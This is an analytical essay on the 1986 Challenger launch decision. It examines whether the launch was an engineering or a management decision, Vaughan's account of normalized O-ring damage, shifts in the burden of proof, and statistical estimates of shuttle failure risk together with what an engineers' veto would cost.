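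### Was the launch an engineering decision?

Harris and colleagues apply their test to Mason's hat remark, which they take to mean that the launch should be a management decision. Their defense of him is fuller than his own.

Mason would need to show that recommending the launch did not force an unacceptable compromise on the engineers, and his testimony contains two arguments for this. First, he believed the engineers disagreed with one another, and if they did, launching was presumably not a clear breach of their standards. Second, no one could calculate how the primary O-ring would behave, and engineers prefer to rely on calculations. Mason could therefore say that the decision that night lacked both features of the clearest engineering decisions, which are agreement among the experts and numbers that plainly support one option.

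He would also need to show that the decision affected Thiokol's well-being. Harris and colleagues suggest that he could have pointed to the company's contract with NASA, which was up for renewal. Details given in 2013 by Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, support this argument. Thiokol was the only supplier of the shuttle's solid rocket motors, and a competitor, Hercules, had objected to this in 1983. In late 1985 NASA said that no other supplier was economically comparable but that it was still considering a second supplier for national security reasons. NASA also delayed a related contract, and Thiokol's managers feared that it wanted to use the unsigned contract as leverage.

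Harris and colleagues still conclude that the launch was an engineering decision, though perhaps not a clear-cut one. They give four reasons:

- Nothing showed that advising against the launch would threaten Thiokol's survival or do it fundamental harm, and engineering considerations should have had priority anyway.
- Engineers change their criteria only in small steps, and this launch was more than 20 degrees colder than any before it.
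- The data were limited, but they did point toward danger, and engineers knew that the O-ring material was sensitive to temperature.
- Lives were at stake. Engineers' codes require unusual caution in such cases, especially when the people at risk have not consented to a special danger, and the astronauts did not know about the O-rings. Thiokol had also let the burden of proof shift to those who opposed the launch.

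The point about Thiokol's survival is the weakest of these, given what Hoke reports about the contract. But Harris and colleagues' argument does not depend on it, because a management decision has to meet both of their conditions. Even the certain loss of the contract would not have made the launch Mason's decision if launching forced engineers to compromise on safety.

Someone had to judge how a stiff rubber ring would behave in a joint that opened within a fraction of a second. That was an engineering question, and it would have been one even if all the evidence had suggested that cold was harmless. Mason was right that answering it would take a judgment rather than a calculation, but the judgment was about rubber and hot gas, so it was still an engineering judgment.

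Harris and colleagues go too far when they say that engineers should have had the final say on whether to launch. Thiokol's engineers could judge whether the joint was safe enough at 29°F. If they had said yes, NASA's managers could still have postponed the flight for reasons unrelated to the joint. The four reasons support letting engineers stop a launch, but not letting them order one.

### Technical decisions that endanger nobody

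Almost every decision about a product needs some engineering expertise. Even when Jane's valves are equally safe, an engineer has to establish that. Read literally, the definition would make nearly every product decision an engineering decision, and many would also meet both conditions for a management decision.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which publishes opinions on real and hypothetical cases, gives engineers less authority. In NSPE's *Signing of Drawings By Engineer In Industry* (1988), a computer manufacturer wanted to change an engineer's design to make it cheaper to produce. The engineer found that the changes would make the equipment less reliable and greatly increase warranty claims, but nothing suggested that it would be dangerous. Her supervisor, who was not an engineer, asked her to sign the drawings, and she did so after raising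 her concerns. The board ruled that she should have argued the technical points vigorously and gone to more senior managers when her supervisor would not listen, but it did not say that the decision was hers.

An earlier opinion, NSPE's *Quality of Product*, concerned a company that was losing sales to cheaper competitors and told its engineers to redesign a well-regarded product at lower quality. Some engineers worried that this would mislead customers who trusted the brand. The redesign needed engineering expertise, but the board called the choice "exclusively a matter for management determination". The engineers could offer their opinions and had to point out any safety hazards.

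The NSPE board was a little more generous to an engineer at a defense contractor who complained that a subcontractor's work involved excessive costs and delays. His managers put him on probation. The case involved public money but no danger, and the board held that he had a right, but no duty, to keep protesting as a matter of conscience.

These opinions suggest that a decision stops being the managers' to make when it involves danger, but not merely because it is technically difficult. The opinion about quality predates 1980, and according to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, opinions that old may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. But the 1988 opinion suggests the same conclusion.

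Harris and colleagues give a partial answer, because they say they describe the usual features of clear cases rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. Dividing the decision would be more useful. Engineers can say how often the cheaper computer will break down, and managers can decide whether to sell a computer that breaks down that often. This works well when a breakdown costs only money, but when it could kill someone, the engineers' code of ethics also applies to the decision to sell.

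### What makes a compromise unacceptable?

Harris and colleagues leave "unacceptable" undefined because they think people will agree on the clear cases without a definition, and that no definition would settle all the controversial ones. They also admit that if engineers want far more than acceptable safety, it is not clear that their judgment should prevail. In another of their examples, one manufacturing process is so expensive that it might ruin the company. The alternative pollutes more, but nobody knows whether the extra pollution seriously threatens anyone's health. They say reasonable people could disagree about whether engineering or management considerations should take priority.

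This is a fair defense of leaving the word vague, but it leaves open who should apply the word. If managers decide which compromises are acceptable, they can keep any decision for themselves, so the condition gives no protection. If engineers decide, they can take over any decision by calling the compromise unacceptable. Jane's specification avoids the problem because she and her manager can both look it up.

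New products often have no such specification. In NSPE's *Public Health, Safety and Welfare* (2017), a consumer product had passed its maker's standard safety tests, but an engineer noticed that it performed inconsistently, thought this raised safety concerns, and asked for another series of tests. The company refused because of the cost and delay. No government or industry standard dealt specifically with the product, and the board found the refusal "not unreasonable". It added that no black-and-white standard applies to such cases. The engineer, who later left the company, could still testify at a public hearing on safety standards.

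The board had been stricter in a 1984 case, which it cited in its opinion on the computer drawings. An engineer had recommended a full-time representative on a construction site because the work was dangerous. The client said this would cost too much, and the engineer continued without one. The state's rules may not have required a representative, but the board said the engineer should have insisted on one or left the project. So an engineer's own judgment can set the minimum safety standard when no published rule does. The board seems to have been stricter in this case because the construction engineer had concluded that the work was dangerous, while the product engineer had only a suspicion and wanted tests to check it.

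That result is awkward for anyone who thinks Thiokol's engineers were right, because they had no proof either. Hoke, by contrast, says that corporate decision makers should never ask technical staff to prove that a project will fail and must expect proof that it is safe. Like Luegenbiehl and Davis, she thinks the rule that safety is paramount still binds professionals who have become managers.

Her rule gives a clear answer about *Challenger*, because nobody had shown that the motor was safe in such cold. It is less clear about the consumer product, which had passed the usual tests. No number of tests can prove that a product is perfectly safe, so someone still has to decide when the company has done enough.

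### When engineers disagree

Agreeing that a decision belongs to engineers does not settle what to do, because the engineers may disagree. Harris points out that such disputes are often about facts. Two engineers can both want the safest design and disagree about which one it is.

In another of its early opinions, NSPE considered a machine that one company had designed and another was going to build. The builder's engineers found what they thought were miscalculations and warned that the machine might endanger the lives of people near it. The designers replied that it was safe, and the builder's managers told their engineers to go ahead. The board treated this as an honest difference of opinion and recommended sending the question to impartial experts, such as a technical society in the field. It said the engineers should refuse to take part until they were satisfied, even if they lost their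 jobs.

The board relied on an outside opinion and on a rule about what the objectors should do in the meantime, rather than trying to work out which engineers knew more. On the night of 27 January, Thiokol could have consulted a technical society only by waiting, which its engineers had recommended. Mason, himself an engineer, had a technical argument for launching, so calling the launch an engineering decision would not have been enough to stop it. Thiokol also needed a rule for what to do while its engineers disagreed.

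The board's rule would have helped only if the launch could not have gone ahead without the people who objected. An engineer who refuses to take part keeps her name off the work, but her employer may find someone else to do it, as Thiokol did when McDonald refused to sign.

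## Did engineers and managers really form two camps?

Telling the Challenger story as a fight between engineers and managers puts several people on the wrong side. McDonald, who refused to sign, was a manager. So was Ebeling, who had telephoned him that afternoon about the forecast. In Retro Report's documentary *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, McDonald recalls answering that he was "really worried about these O-ring seals". Mason, who argued for launching, was an engineer.

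The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the fullest case against that story in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that she believed it at first. She was collecting cases of misconduct by organizations and expected NASA to be one, because the Rogers Commission had described managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. She dropped her hypothesis and spent years on the records, which included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the people interviewed had never testified to the Commission.

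The transcripts showed that engineers at the teleconference were less united than the hearings made them look. Fifteen working engineers took part, and the Commission called the seven who opposed the launch to testify but none of those who favored it. Vaughan attributes this to hindsight and a three-month deadline, not bad faith. Her count covers the whole teleconference, so it does not contradict Boisjoly, who said only that no engineer in the Utah room had spoken in favor of launching.

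### How damage became normal

Vaughan's most important evidence comes from the years before that evening. The design specifications allowed no erosion of the O-rings, yet a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight. The engineers first treated this as a sign of danger. They then worked out how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, found that the damage was well within that limit, and recommended flying again. When the next flight succeeded, their decision became a precedent. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and went through the same steps.

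Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. "Deviance" here means that a part did not perform as its designers expected, and people can get used to it while following every rule. According to Vaughan, managers and engineers made these decisions together and agreed about them. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had themselves produced the charts and risk assessments that justified the earlier flights.

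The damage was also easy to misread. After a flight with damage, engineers might make a repair and then see several flights without damage, which suggested that they had solved the problem. Some damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so common that it stopped alarming people. NASA's system for catching mistakes was a four-level Flight Readiness Review, in which outsiders looked for holes in the engineers' reasoning before each launch. At the lowest level, the engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top level, the presentation was down to two pages and ten minutes and left out most of the doubts.

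The Commission was shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found that the words also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts, because NASA required engineers to state that they had judged any remaining risk. In 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage, then waived it before every remaining flight that year. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but Vaughan explains that a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and that managers had allowed an exception.

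Vaughan is less convincing about Boisjoly's letter of July 1985, which warned of a catastrophe. She thinks NASA's staff would not have found the word alarming, because "catastrophe" was an official category for the worst result of a part's failure and applied to more than 700 parts. She may be right about NASA's staff, but Boisjoly was writing to his own vice president, and he spelled out that he meant the loss of human life. Murata (2006), in *From Challenger to Columbia*, follows Vaughan's book in saying that Boisjoly considered the joint an acceptable risk until the teleconference, because he trusted the second O-ring. Perhaps he thought the joint needed an urgent redesign but could fly in the meantime, which is roughly the approach Thiokol was taking.

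In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), a long and hostile review of the book, the philosopher Robert Allinson repeats Feynman's objection to the engineers' margins. Suppose a new bridge carries its expected load, but a crack runs a third of the way through a beam. Nobody should say that the bridge has a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Thiokol's executives reasoned this way on 27 January when they relied on the margin for erosion.

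At Thiokol, the engineers had been changing their own standard for years without being told to think like managers. Vaughan can accept this, since she claims only that the engineers believed in their safety margins. But it is a problem for Davis and for Harris and colleagues, who rely on engineers to keep to their standards under pressure from managers.

Vaughan explains this partly by how engineers learn their profession. They train for workplaces where money is short and they have to trade off safety, cost and schedule. Cost had affected which problems people worked on long before anyone argued about the cold. A manager on the booster project told her in 1992 that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because if a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. "That didn't have serious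 economic consequences."

### What did Mason mean by a management decision?

William Lynch and Ronald Kline, who study technology and its history, used Vaughan's research to criticize how ethics courses teach the case. All 34 participants in the teleconference were engineers by training. They quote Larry Wear, an engineer at Marshall, who told Vaughan that there weren't any "pure management people" in the group. In Lynch and Kline's view, the "management decision" Mason asked for was an established, if often informal, way to settle disagreements among engineers, not a business decision in place of an engineering one. Someone senior, with experience as an engineer, heard both sides and decided.

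Kilminster said of the meeting that the engineers seemed to differ, that NASA wanted a single engineering opinion, and that somebody therefore had to collect the arguments and judge. Lund said that Mason had been asking him for his best judgment and certainly didn't want to do something "dumb" like losing the shuttle. The executives also had two technical points to discuss, the leak on a warm flight and their trust in the second ring.

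Lynch and Kline also noticed that working engineers at NASA and Thiokol had to support their advice with numbers, while managers could rely on experience when the data were insufficient. When Boisjoly said that the cold was "away from goodness", he was giving an experienced specialist's judgment, but people at NASA called statements like that "an emotional argument". Larry Sayer, another Thiokol employee, remembered that Lund turned to the engineers who had prepared the data, apparently hoping that someone could strengthen the case, but nobody said anything.

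If this is right, putting on the management hat meant being allowed to decide without a calculation. That fits Mason's testimony that the question needed a judgment. It fits Lund's behavior less well, because his original advice to wait had already given Mason an experienced engineer's judgment, made without a calculation.

The procedure also depended on the engineers disagreeing, and Mason had left them out of the poll that might have shown whether they did. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, generally admires Vaughan's book but thinks this exclusion matters. Vaughan seems to have had fairly limited access to events inside Thiokol, and its engineers took the extremely unusual step of advising against launching without hard evidence to support them. Meiksins suggests that the engineers may have been more worried before January 1986 than the records show.

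Vaughan shows that the managers followed NASA's procedures, and she treats this as evidence that they did nothing underhanded. Meiksins objected that people can use a procedure to cover a decision they know to be wrong. He acknowledged that he had no evidence that anyone had done this, but he thought her argument "tends to assume what needs to be proven".

### Did the burden of proof shift?

Lund, Boisjoly, McDonald and Russell all said that the burden of proof had shifted that night. Vaughan's explanation is that NASA challenged its contractors whatever they recommended. As long as Thiokol recommended launching, it had to defend the safety of its motors. On 27 January it recommended a delay, so it had to defend its claim that there was a danger. Lynch and Kline conclude that NASA "questioned both recommendations equally" and that Boisjoly mistook a change in his own company's position for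 a change in NASA's procedure.

In a passage that Allinson quotes from her book, Vaughan says that the burden of proof "did shift" because the contractor's position had shifted. Allinson replies that the burden always rests on those who want to change the status quo, and that launching would be such a change.

Part of the disagreement is about what the status quo was. Allinson takes it to be a shuttle standing on the ground, while for NASA's managers it was a launch they had approved two weeks earlier, based on several years of analysis. The new evidence about temperature did not persuade the managers, so the approval stood.

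Suppose Thiokol has the same inconclusive data on two nights. On the first night it recommends launching, NASA asks for proof that the motor is safe, and the shuttle stays on the ground because Thiokol cannot supply it. On the second night it recommends waiting, NASA asks for proof of the danger, and the shuttle flies because Thiokol cannot supply that either. NASA is equally demanding both times, but the crew is at risk only on the second night. Lynch and Kline may therefore be right about how NASA questioned Thiokol, while Boisjoly was right about the effect of that questioning.

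Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, says that NASA's managers made their customary challenges "in unusually harsh ways" and intimidated Thiokol's people. She also thinks that a recommendation to launch should rest on rigorous numbers, but that when conditions are unprecedented and the engineers closest to the hardware want to wait, their observations and intuitions should be enough. Allinson wanted something close to this, though he does not give her credit for it.

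Thiokol could have made a better case for delay with the data it had. After the accident, two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with damage on every launch, including those that had gone well. Lynch and Kline report that every flight below 63°F had O-ring trouble. Vaughan thinks this comparison would have stopped the launch. Nobody made it on 27 January, partly because the engineers, who wanted a delay, were themselves working to the launch schedule. They wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin in Florida, so they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers then found mistakes in them.

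Like Thiokol, Rockwell had doubts about the launch. It had built the orbiter and was worried about ice, and it said it could not assure NASA that the launch was safe. Allinson thinks this alone should have stopped the countdown. It certainly should have if contractors still had to show that a launch was safe.

The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 makes it harder to blame the shift on Thiokol's change of position. Insulating foam hit the wing during the ascent, and engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers turned them down. The accident investigation board, which Murata quotes, said that the engineers had found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". Nobody had withdrawn a recommendation to launch, because the shuttle was already in flight when the issue arose, but foam had hit shuttles many times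 before and all of them had returned.

Normalization of deviance explains both cases better than NASA's habit of challenging everyone does. Once people have accepted an anomaly several times, anyone who objects to it has to explain why this time is different. Thiokol's engineers had helped shift the burden of proof onto objectors for years, but they noticed this only when they objected themselves.

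### Rank and customers

Because Vaughan explains so much by shared beliefs, several critics think she pays too little attention to power. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, quote the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warns that explaining disasters by culture can obscure the different interests inside an organization. Thiokol's managers and engineers may all have thought like engineers, but only four of them had a vote. One engineer told investigators in March 1986 that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but he was "not of that grade structure".

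NASA was also Thiokol's customer. Meiksins points out that the company raised its concerns only when NASA asked about the cold, and that NASA reacted aggressively to the answer. He suspects that this relationship influenced the decision and perhaps earlier ones. This view remains common. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, an article about Vaughan's work, says that Thiokol's managers were "pressured by NASA" when they overruled their engineers.

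Vaughan describes how rank and distance kept people from learning what others thought. During the caucus, Thiokol's engineers did not know that people in Alabama and Florida expected the launch to be called off. When Thiokol came back with its new recommendation, those people did not know that the engineers still objected. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that an organization's structure can hide information without anyone deciding to hide it. The term fits a teleconference without video, but it fits the recommendation Kilminster read out less well, because he and the other executives had just spent half an hour hearing the objections.

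Before publishing the book, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Most corrected small facts, and only Boisjoly rejected the interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson had the same complaint. He quotes her as writing that the participants were unlikely to have decided otherwise, given the cultures they belonged to, and he thinks this claim relieves everyone of responsibility.

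Allinson overstates his case. In her 1998 article, Vaughan says that people must be held responsible when their actions cause harm, but that punishing them is not enough because their successors will face the same pressures. Allinson also writes that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against flying, but the engineers never voted, and Vaughan found that some of them favored the launch. He is more convincing when he says that following the rules is a poor excuse if the rules allow managers to keep a serious dispute from their superiors.

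Lynch and Kline object that Vaughan leaves engineers with little they can do themselves, because she doubts that reorganizing NASA would prevent the next mistake and does not want to blame individuals. They want engineers to learn to notice small precedents while they can still reverse them. Murata finds the revised history, including Lynch and Kline's version, more realistic than the textbook one but also more pessimistic and harder to use in teaching. He says the textbooks have a similar weakness, because they hold up Boisjoly as a model without saying what he could have done to succeed.

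Dekker and Nyce discuss a 2004 analysis in which Feldman traced the shuttle accidents to NASA's organizational habits but called on engineering societies to punish engineers who failed to prevent harm, if necessary by revoking their licenses. Dekker and Nyce object that this puts the burden on people with little power. Davis avoids part of this objection because he directs most of his criticism at Lund, who had a vote.

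### Were the two groups growing apart?

*NASA Cultures*, part of a 2006 volume on the history of spaceflight, summarizes the historian Alexander Brown's comparison of the official reports on three NASA accidents. In the report on the 1967 Apollo fire, which killed three astronauts on the ground, the important division was between the engineers who designed and managed the spacecraft and the technicians who built it. In the *Challenger* and *Columbia* reports, it was between the managers who ran the shuttle program and the engineers who maintained and analyzed the vehicle.

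Brown connects this with changes in engineering. Computer models replaced calculations that engineers could check by hand, and universities taught more science and less design. Before the loss of *Columbia*, engineers at Boeing used a computer model called Crater to predict the damage the foam had done, without knowing the model's limits. Senior managers had also replaced systems engineering, a way of organizing a whole project, with newer management methods, while the engineers kept using its tools.

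Some of the growing separation may come from how investigators wrote their reports. Brown himself notes that they explained management failures by NASA's history and culture but treated technical failures as having no history. The *Columbia* report was also not independent of the debate about *Challenger*, since Vaughan wrote most of its chapter on history.

Her own chapter in *NASA Cultures* suggests that the separation was not permanent. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the start and had budgeted for replacing them, so both managers and engineers regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Before *Columbia*'s last flight, there was no series of worried memos about foam like the one about the O-rings. The two sides formed only after the foam hit the wing, when engineers wanted pictures and needed a manager's permission to get them.

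### Jobs and standards

Vaughan's research makes it hard to sort the people in the *Challenger* case into engineers who cared about safety and managers who cared about the schedule. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between engineering judgment and management judgment, because Harris and colleagues' test depends on standards, not job titles. Wear's remark that everyone on the line was an engineer does not show which standards they used.

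Lynch and Kline's other main example, the DC-10 airliner, shows why the distinction is still useful. In 1972 a cargo door came off a DC-10 in flight, and the cabin floor partly collapsed, damaging some of the control lines. Dan Applegate, the director of product engineering at the subcontractor Convair, urged his company to press the plane's maker, McDonnell Douglas, for a redesign. Two managers above him refused, which Lynch and Kline trace to a contract that made Convair responsible for design changes. Applegate was a manager too, but he was asking whether the floor would hold, while his superiors were worried about who would pay. In 1974 a door blew out on another DC-10 soon after it left Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

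The distinction also describes jobs, as in Davis's argument about Lund's post. That argument would hold even if all four executives had been equally good engineers who wanted the astronauts to live.

But giving someone the job is not enough if the standard has already been loosened. On the second shuttle flight, an engineer could have objected that the specifications allowed no erosion. By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers had approved so much erosion that they had to argue about how much more the cold would cause.

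## Is it for engineers to say how much risk is acceptable?

Each time Thiokol's engineers approved another flight with eroded O-rings, they estimated how likely the joint was to fail and also decided that a crew could fly with a risk of that size. The estimate required knowledge of rubber, metal and hot gas, but deciding to accept the risk meant weighing people's lives against the purpose of the flight, which an engineering degree does not teach.

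This suggests a simple division of labor, in which engineers say how likely a failure is and someone else decides whether that is low enough. Harris and colleagues instead count any decision that falls under the duty to protect public safety as an engineering decision. Dividing the work this way would limit engineers' authority without letting managers rewrite their calculations, but it works only if engineers can estimate the likelihood of failure without first deciding how much a mistake would matter.

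### Rudner's argument

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even scientists have to judge how much risk of error is acceptable. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

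The same choice appears in statistics as the significance level. A scientist who tests at the 5% level accepts that, over the long run, one in twenty tests where there is no effect will appear to show one. She cannot derive the 5% from the mathematics. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's physicists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was confident enough.

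Thiokol told NASA by fax that the temperature data were "not conclusive". Whether evidence is conclusive depends on the standard of proof as well as the data. Evidence too weak for a journal article may be strong enough to justify postponing a launch with seven people aboard. Lund, who testified that he could not prove the motor would fail, was applying a standard that made sense only if a needless delay was about as bad as losing the crew.

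The main objection to Rudner is that a scientist does not have to accept or reject hypotheses. She can report that the probability of failure is 13% and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that reporting 13% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 13%, so the scientist must still judge whether the evidence is strong enough. This reply is weak because people can be unsure whether it will rain without accepting a hypothesis about exactly how unsure they are. Also, if accepting one hypothesis always required accepting another, the process would never end.

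Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's critics had a point but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of her case rests on the difference between private and public decisions, which matters for engineers too. An engineer can keep a vague worry to herself, but once a customer asks for advice she has to express it in some form, and any form may mislead. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly admitted that he had no number instead of inventing one he could not defend, and his concern then counted for less than it deserved.

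Verbal descriptions of risk can be as misleading as numbers. After the accident, a committee examined NASA's method for ranking dangerous parts, which used labels such as "likely" and "very unlikely". According to the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, "very unlikely" seemed to mean about one in a hundred for a part without a backup, but could mean one in a million for a part with one. Two engineers who agreed about a part could still label it differently.

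Values get into engineering advice, but that is no reason to let them change the risk estimate. An engineer who thinks the risk is 2% but reports 10% because a crash would be terrible has herself decided how much risk is acceptable and hidden that decision from everyone else. She should report 2%, say how uncertain she is, and argue separately that 2% is too much. Similarly, Rudner thought scientists could not avoid value judgments and should therefore make them openly.

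### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

At NASA, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew differed by a factor of a thousand. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, gives the working engineers' figure as roughly 1 in 100 and the managers' as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

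*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was about 22% by the engineers' figure and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. One accident is not much data, but it fits the engineers' figure far better.

The managers' figure also conflicted with the history of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed. Feynman thought that a failure rate of about 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design and that special care might get it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two of these rockets. NASA officials replied that the record came from unmanned flights, and that on a manned flight "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant the latter, they had reported a standard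 for acceptable risk as an estimate.

A failure risk of 1 in 100,000 is more believable for a single part than for the whole shuttle. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, published before flights resumed in 1988, reported that the shuttle *Discovery* had 1,232 parts whose failure could end the mission. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail was still about 1.2%, close to the engineers' estimate for the whole vehicle.

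Engineers disagreed among themselves as well. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected these estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers gave a risk estimate closer to that of NASA's managers than to that of the engineers at Marshall. They knew the engine best, but they also worked for the company that sold it. A rule that engineers should estimate the risk would not have settled which engineers NASA should believe.

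Even 1 in 100 now looks too optimistic. A study by NASA's safety office put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, including *Challenger*'s last, according to a Florida Today story quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). Orr (2015), who analyzed errors in the shuttle's flight software, cites a slightly lower figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA paper that calculated how the risk changed over thirty years.

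These later figures may be too high. If they were right, there was only about a 7% chance that the first 24 flights would all come back, and they all did. But even if the true risk was half as large, the engineers had underestimated it by a factor of about five. Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Meanwhile, NASA was flying more often, and each success made the shuttle look more reliable.

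### The risk on a cold morning

Thiokol had to judge how dangerous it would be to launch at about 31°F, and none of these averages measured that. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to estimate the danger in a 1989 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, using only data from before the accident. In the introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, they ask what would have counted as proof that launching was unsafe. They say the answer has to be a probability because the joints did not behave the same way every time.

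A chart from the teleconference plotted temperature against the number of damaged O-rings in the field joints. It left out the flights without O-ring damage, which the Commission's investigators later included. Its seven points formed a U shape, with more damage at the cold and warm ends than in the middle. Cherry suggests that people might have read even this incomplete chart correctly if the warmest flight had shown one damaged ring instead of two.

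Dalal and his colleagues used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut that minimum to about 2%. An engineer with these figures could have answered the request to quantify her concern.

She would still have had to explain how uncertain they were, since no shuttle had flown anywhere near that cold. The National Academies committee worked through a similar calculation, which it offered only as an illustration of the method. For each joint, it multiplied four probabilities:

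- The cold would lead to erosion of the primary O-ring. The best estimate was 95%, but the data allowed anything from about 50% to 100%.
- Gas would then blow past the eroded ring, as it had in 7 of 24 cases.
- The gas would erode the secondary ring, as it had in 2 of 7 cases.
- The eroded secondary ring would fail. This had never happened, so there was no record to count.

Someone who knew the joint had to supply the last number, the probability that an eroded ring would fail. If it was 25%, the best estimates gave about an 11% chance that at least one of the six joints would fail, and the committee's 90% interval ran from 1% to 12%. The same formula gives 39% if the eroded ring was certain to fail, and just over 2% if it would fail only one time in twenty. So even a careful statistical estimate depended heavily on an engineer's judgment about the ring, which is a good reason to leave the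 estimating to engineers.

Engineers' technical knowledge is a better reason to let them estimate a risk than to let them decide whether it is acceptable. Thiokol's engineers had been willing to launch at 53°F. Dalal and colleagues' analysis put the risk at about 2% at 60°F and higher at 53°F, and few people would board an airliner with a 2% chance of crashing. The engineers did not have these figures on 27 January and might have asked for a warmer day if they had. But by setting a limit of 53°F, they too were accepting a risk on the crew's behalf, and they could not determine from their knowledge of O-rings whether the flight was worth it.

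Engineers can still claim some part in the decision, because they often know whether a risk is avoidable. Someone might reasonably accept a 13% risk on a rescue mission that could not wait, but the same risk is much harder to defend when waiting for warmer weather would remove most of it.

### What an engineers' veto would cost

One way to settle how much risk is acceptable is to stop every launch that engineers object to. Such a veto would also stop some launches that would have gone well. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of launches would end in disaster, and that engineers object to 80% of those and 20% of the rest.

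Out of 1,000 planned launches, 10 would fail, and the engineers object to 8 of them. They also object to 198 of the other 990. A veto would therefore stop 206 launches, or 20.6%, only 8 of which would have failed. NASA would delay nearly 26 launches for each disaster it prevented. The veto is worthwhile if a disaster does more than about 26 times as much harm as a delay, assuming that the delay removes the danger.

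Suppose a launch has probability p of failing, and engineers object to a share h of the launches that would fail and a share f of those that would succeed. If every objection stops a launch, the share of stopped launches that would have failed is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). Dividing 1 by this share gives how many times worse than a delay a disaster must be for stopping these launches to break even.

The engineers' veto could be worthwhile here even though managers could rightly complain that the engineers were wrong 96% of the time. Losing seven people and a spacecraft is surely worse than 26 short delays.

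The answer depends enormously on the first number. If h and f stay at 80% and 20%, the different estimates of the shuttle's risk give these results:

| Chance that a launch would fail | Stopped launches that would have failed | A veto pays if a disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (NASA's later study) | 31% | about 3 delays |
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 3.9% | about 26 delays |
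| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.004% | about 25,000 delays |

A manager who believed the estimate in the bottom row could care deeply about the crew and still think a veto was a waste of money. Whoever controls the estimate therefore has much of the control over the decision, even if someone else officially makes it.

Engineers should estimate the chance of failure. The two rates of objection have to come from records, and they are hard to get. NASA could have counted how often engineers objected before flights that went well. The rate before failures is harder to estimate, because NASA had lost only one shuttle by the end of January 1986 and nobody learns whether a cancelled launch would have failed. Managers know best what a delay costs in wages, contracts and missed opportunities. They can also estimate the cost of a new orbiter and a long interruption of the program, but neither they nor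 the engineers have any special knowledge of what seven lives are worth.

The calculation is simpler for *Challenger* itself, because the engineers had already objected. If waiting for 60°F would have reduced the risk from 13% to 2%, it would have prevented a disaster about 11 times in 100. Waiting would then have been worth it if a disaster was more than about nine times as bad as the delay.

### Mark's twelve launches

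Hans Mark, a senior NASA official before the accident, took part in twelve decisions to launch a shuttle. Lynch and Kline cite his recollection that some engineers opposed the launch every time because they feared that a component would fail catastrophically. NASA delayed some of these launches and went ahead with others, and it did not lose a shuttle on any of the flights.

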